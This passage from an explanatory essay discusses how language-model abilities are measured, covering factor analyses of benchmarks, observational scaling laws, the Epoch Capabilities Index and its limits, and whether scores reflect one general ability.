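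Zhu also extracted three factors to see how much the largest one depended on release date. That factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in it. Removing the date trend lowered its share by 14.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 32.7-point fall to a 5.3-point rise, so these data can't establish how much of the factor is due to release date.

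Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one index, by hiding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better. These results are for linear prediction methods. The single index did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate here.

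The two results are compatible because a second dimension can be too weak to pass the parallel analysis and still improve predictions a little. But the gain doesn't show that the work benchmarks measure something unique. Two of the 12 benchmarks were versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and two others came from a single family. When Zhu hid one benchmark from a pair, the other stayed in the data, and predictions based on three factors can make better use of a closely related benchmark than a plain average can. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four work benchmarks at once.

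The number of factors that researchers find also depends on the rules they use to decide which factors to keep. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. There is therefore no count of language models' abilities that is independent of the tests, the models and the method.

### Observational scaling laws

Researchers can use components for forecasting without deciding what they mean. An ordinary scaling law for benchmark scores relates a model's score to its training compute. Model families trained with different methods can get different scores from the same compute, so each family needs its own curve. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws to avoid this problem, and Kearns describes the method. Ruan and colleagues first summarised seven benchmark scores for 77 models with three principal components, which together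 explained about 97% of the variance. The first component alone explained about 80%.

They then assumed that compute changes a model's position s on these components in a way that depends on its family f:

s ≈ t_f × log(compute) + v_f

Here t_f measures how efficiently the family turns compute into capability, and v_f is the family's starting point. The score on any new task is an S-shaped function of s, and this function is the same for all families. Researchers can therefore fit it to the scores of weak models from many families to forecast those of stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues used this method to forecast scores on several complex tasks, including some supposedly emergent abilities, more accurately than they could with compute or parameter count.

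Kearns also found that scores on other tests predict a model's score better than its size does. In the held-out predictions, the method based on principal components had less than half the average error of one that used only parameter count. This supports the claim that a few numbers predict a model's scores well, but the method would work equally well if the components summarised many separate skills that developers improve together.

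### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces a model's results to one number. Its main purpose is to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

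This is the testing formula described earlier, applied to average scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose both slopes are 1, and one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By the formula, its capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. If model A takes only the easy benchmark and model B only the hard one, and both score 50%, B is two units more capable than A.

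The index summarises known scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the differences between models on average, although it had been fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues ran a better test by using it to predict time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with about 62% for a typical single benchmark with enough data. In the fitted relation, the increase from GPT-4's index score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long.

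Within each of three families of Llama models, capability also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. This resembles Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, but each family had only four models, and the estimated increase ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units across families.

The straight line also depends on how the scale expresses capability. If X = e^C and Y = e^D, the formula becomes

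score = X^α/(X^α + Y^α)

which predicts exactly the same scores. Measured by C, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Measured by X, their capability grew by about 73% a year. The scores can't determine which scale has equal intervals, so the index doesn't settle whether progress is steady or exponential. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its published scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This follows from the choice to report C instead of X.

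### What the index leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software but worse than predicted on a test involving images, where several Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, so it publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 might do as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160.

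The index also leaves out price and speed, and benchmarks cover only part of the work that people want done. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Developers can train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises the index more than it raises general usefulness.

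Model rankings stay fairly stable when researchers change the benchmarks, so they don't depend entirely on one set of tests. *Messier* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 across 74 models between the ECI and a scale fitted to a different collection of tasks. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the ECI correlates at 0.95 with another index across 118 model versions.

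High agreement between indices is still little evidence of what they measure. If a second set of five tests were like the set in the first example, with the same variances but no tests in common, the average scores on the two sets would correlate at 4/4.2, or about 0.95, because averaging removes most of the noise and leaves the effect of scale. A study that Krakauer cites found that general factors from different sets of human tests also correlate at more than 0.95. In both cases the tests have something in common, but it could be one ability, a collection of overlapping processes or a shared history of training.

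### Testing for a common ability

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, contrasts the causal account of measurement described earlier with a representational one, in which a benchmark is a sample of the tasks people care about and the score summarises performance on them. An index can be a good summary without measuring a single cause. A summary is enough for choosing a model for known tasks, but expecting progress in mathematics to bring progress in medicine requires a common cause behind both.

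Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who increases it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but customers want every skill and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but if a developer worked on only one skill, the others would also improve only in the deep world.

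Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component of its benchmark data. Models that rank high on this component do well on multi-step computer tasks but relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models rank highest, which fits their developer's focus on coding. But the component was only borderline significant. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using models with similar results, which can make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

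Training experiments are better evidence because researchers decide what to change. In the earlier comparison of C4 with the Pile, two models with the same design and almost the same loss had opposite strengths. This rules out a strict version of the deep world, in which models differ only in how much of one ability they have. It doesn't rule out a broad ability alongside narrower skills. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

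A general factor also describes only the differences between the models in a sample. Every recent chatbot can write grammatical English, so a grammar test would hardly separate them and would contribute little to the factor, even though grammar is important to everything they do. A factor found in models also may not apply to people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that ten models generally did better on puzzles in text than on puzzles in images. On one type of puzzle, pattern completion, people averaged 81% with images but only 43% with text. The text figure comes from nine people, and the two versions used different items, but the reversal suggests that a difficulty scale fitted to models could give wrong estimates of people's ability.

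Epoch AI suggests testing for a common ability with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed the general index, that would be evidence of a common ability. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. A developer could avoid this problem by training each copy of a model on a different skill, with equal compute, and testing every copy on all the skills. If each copy improved mainly on its own skill, the correlations between released models' scores would have more to do with how developers spend their budgets than with a common ability.
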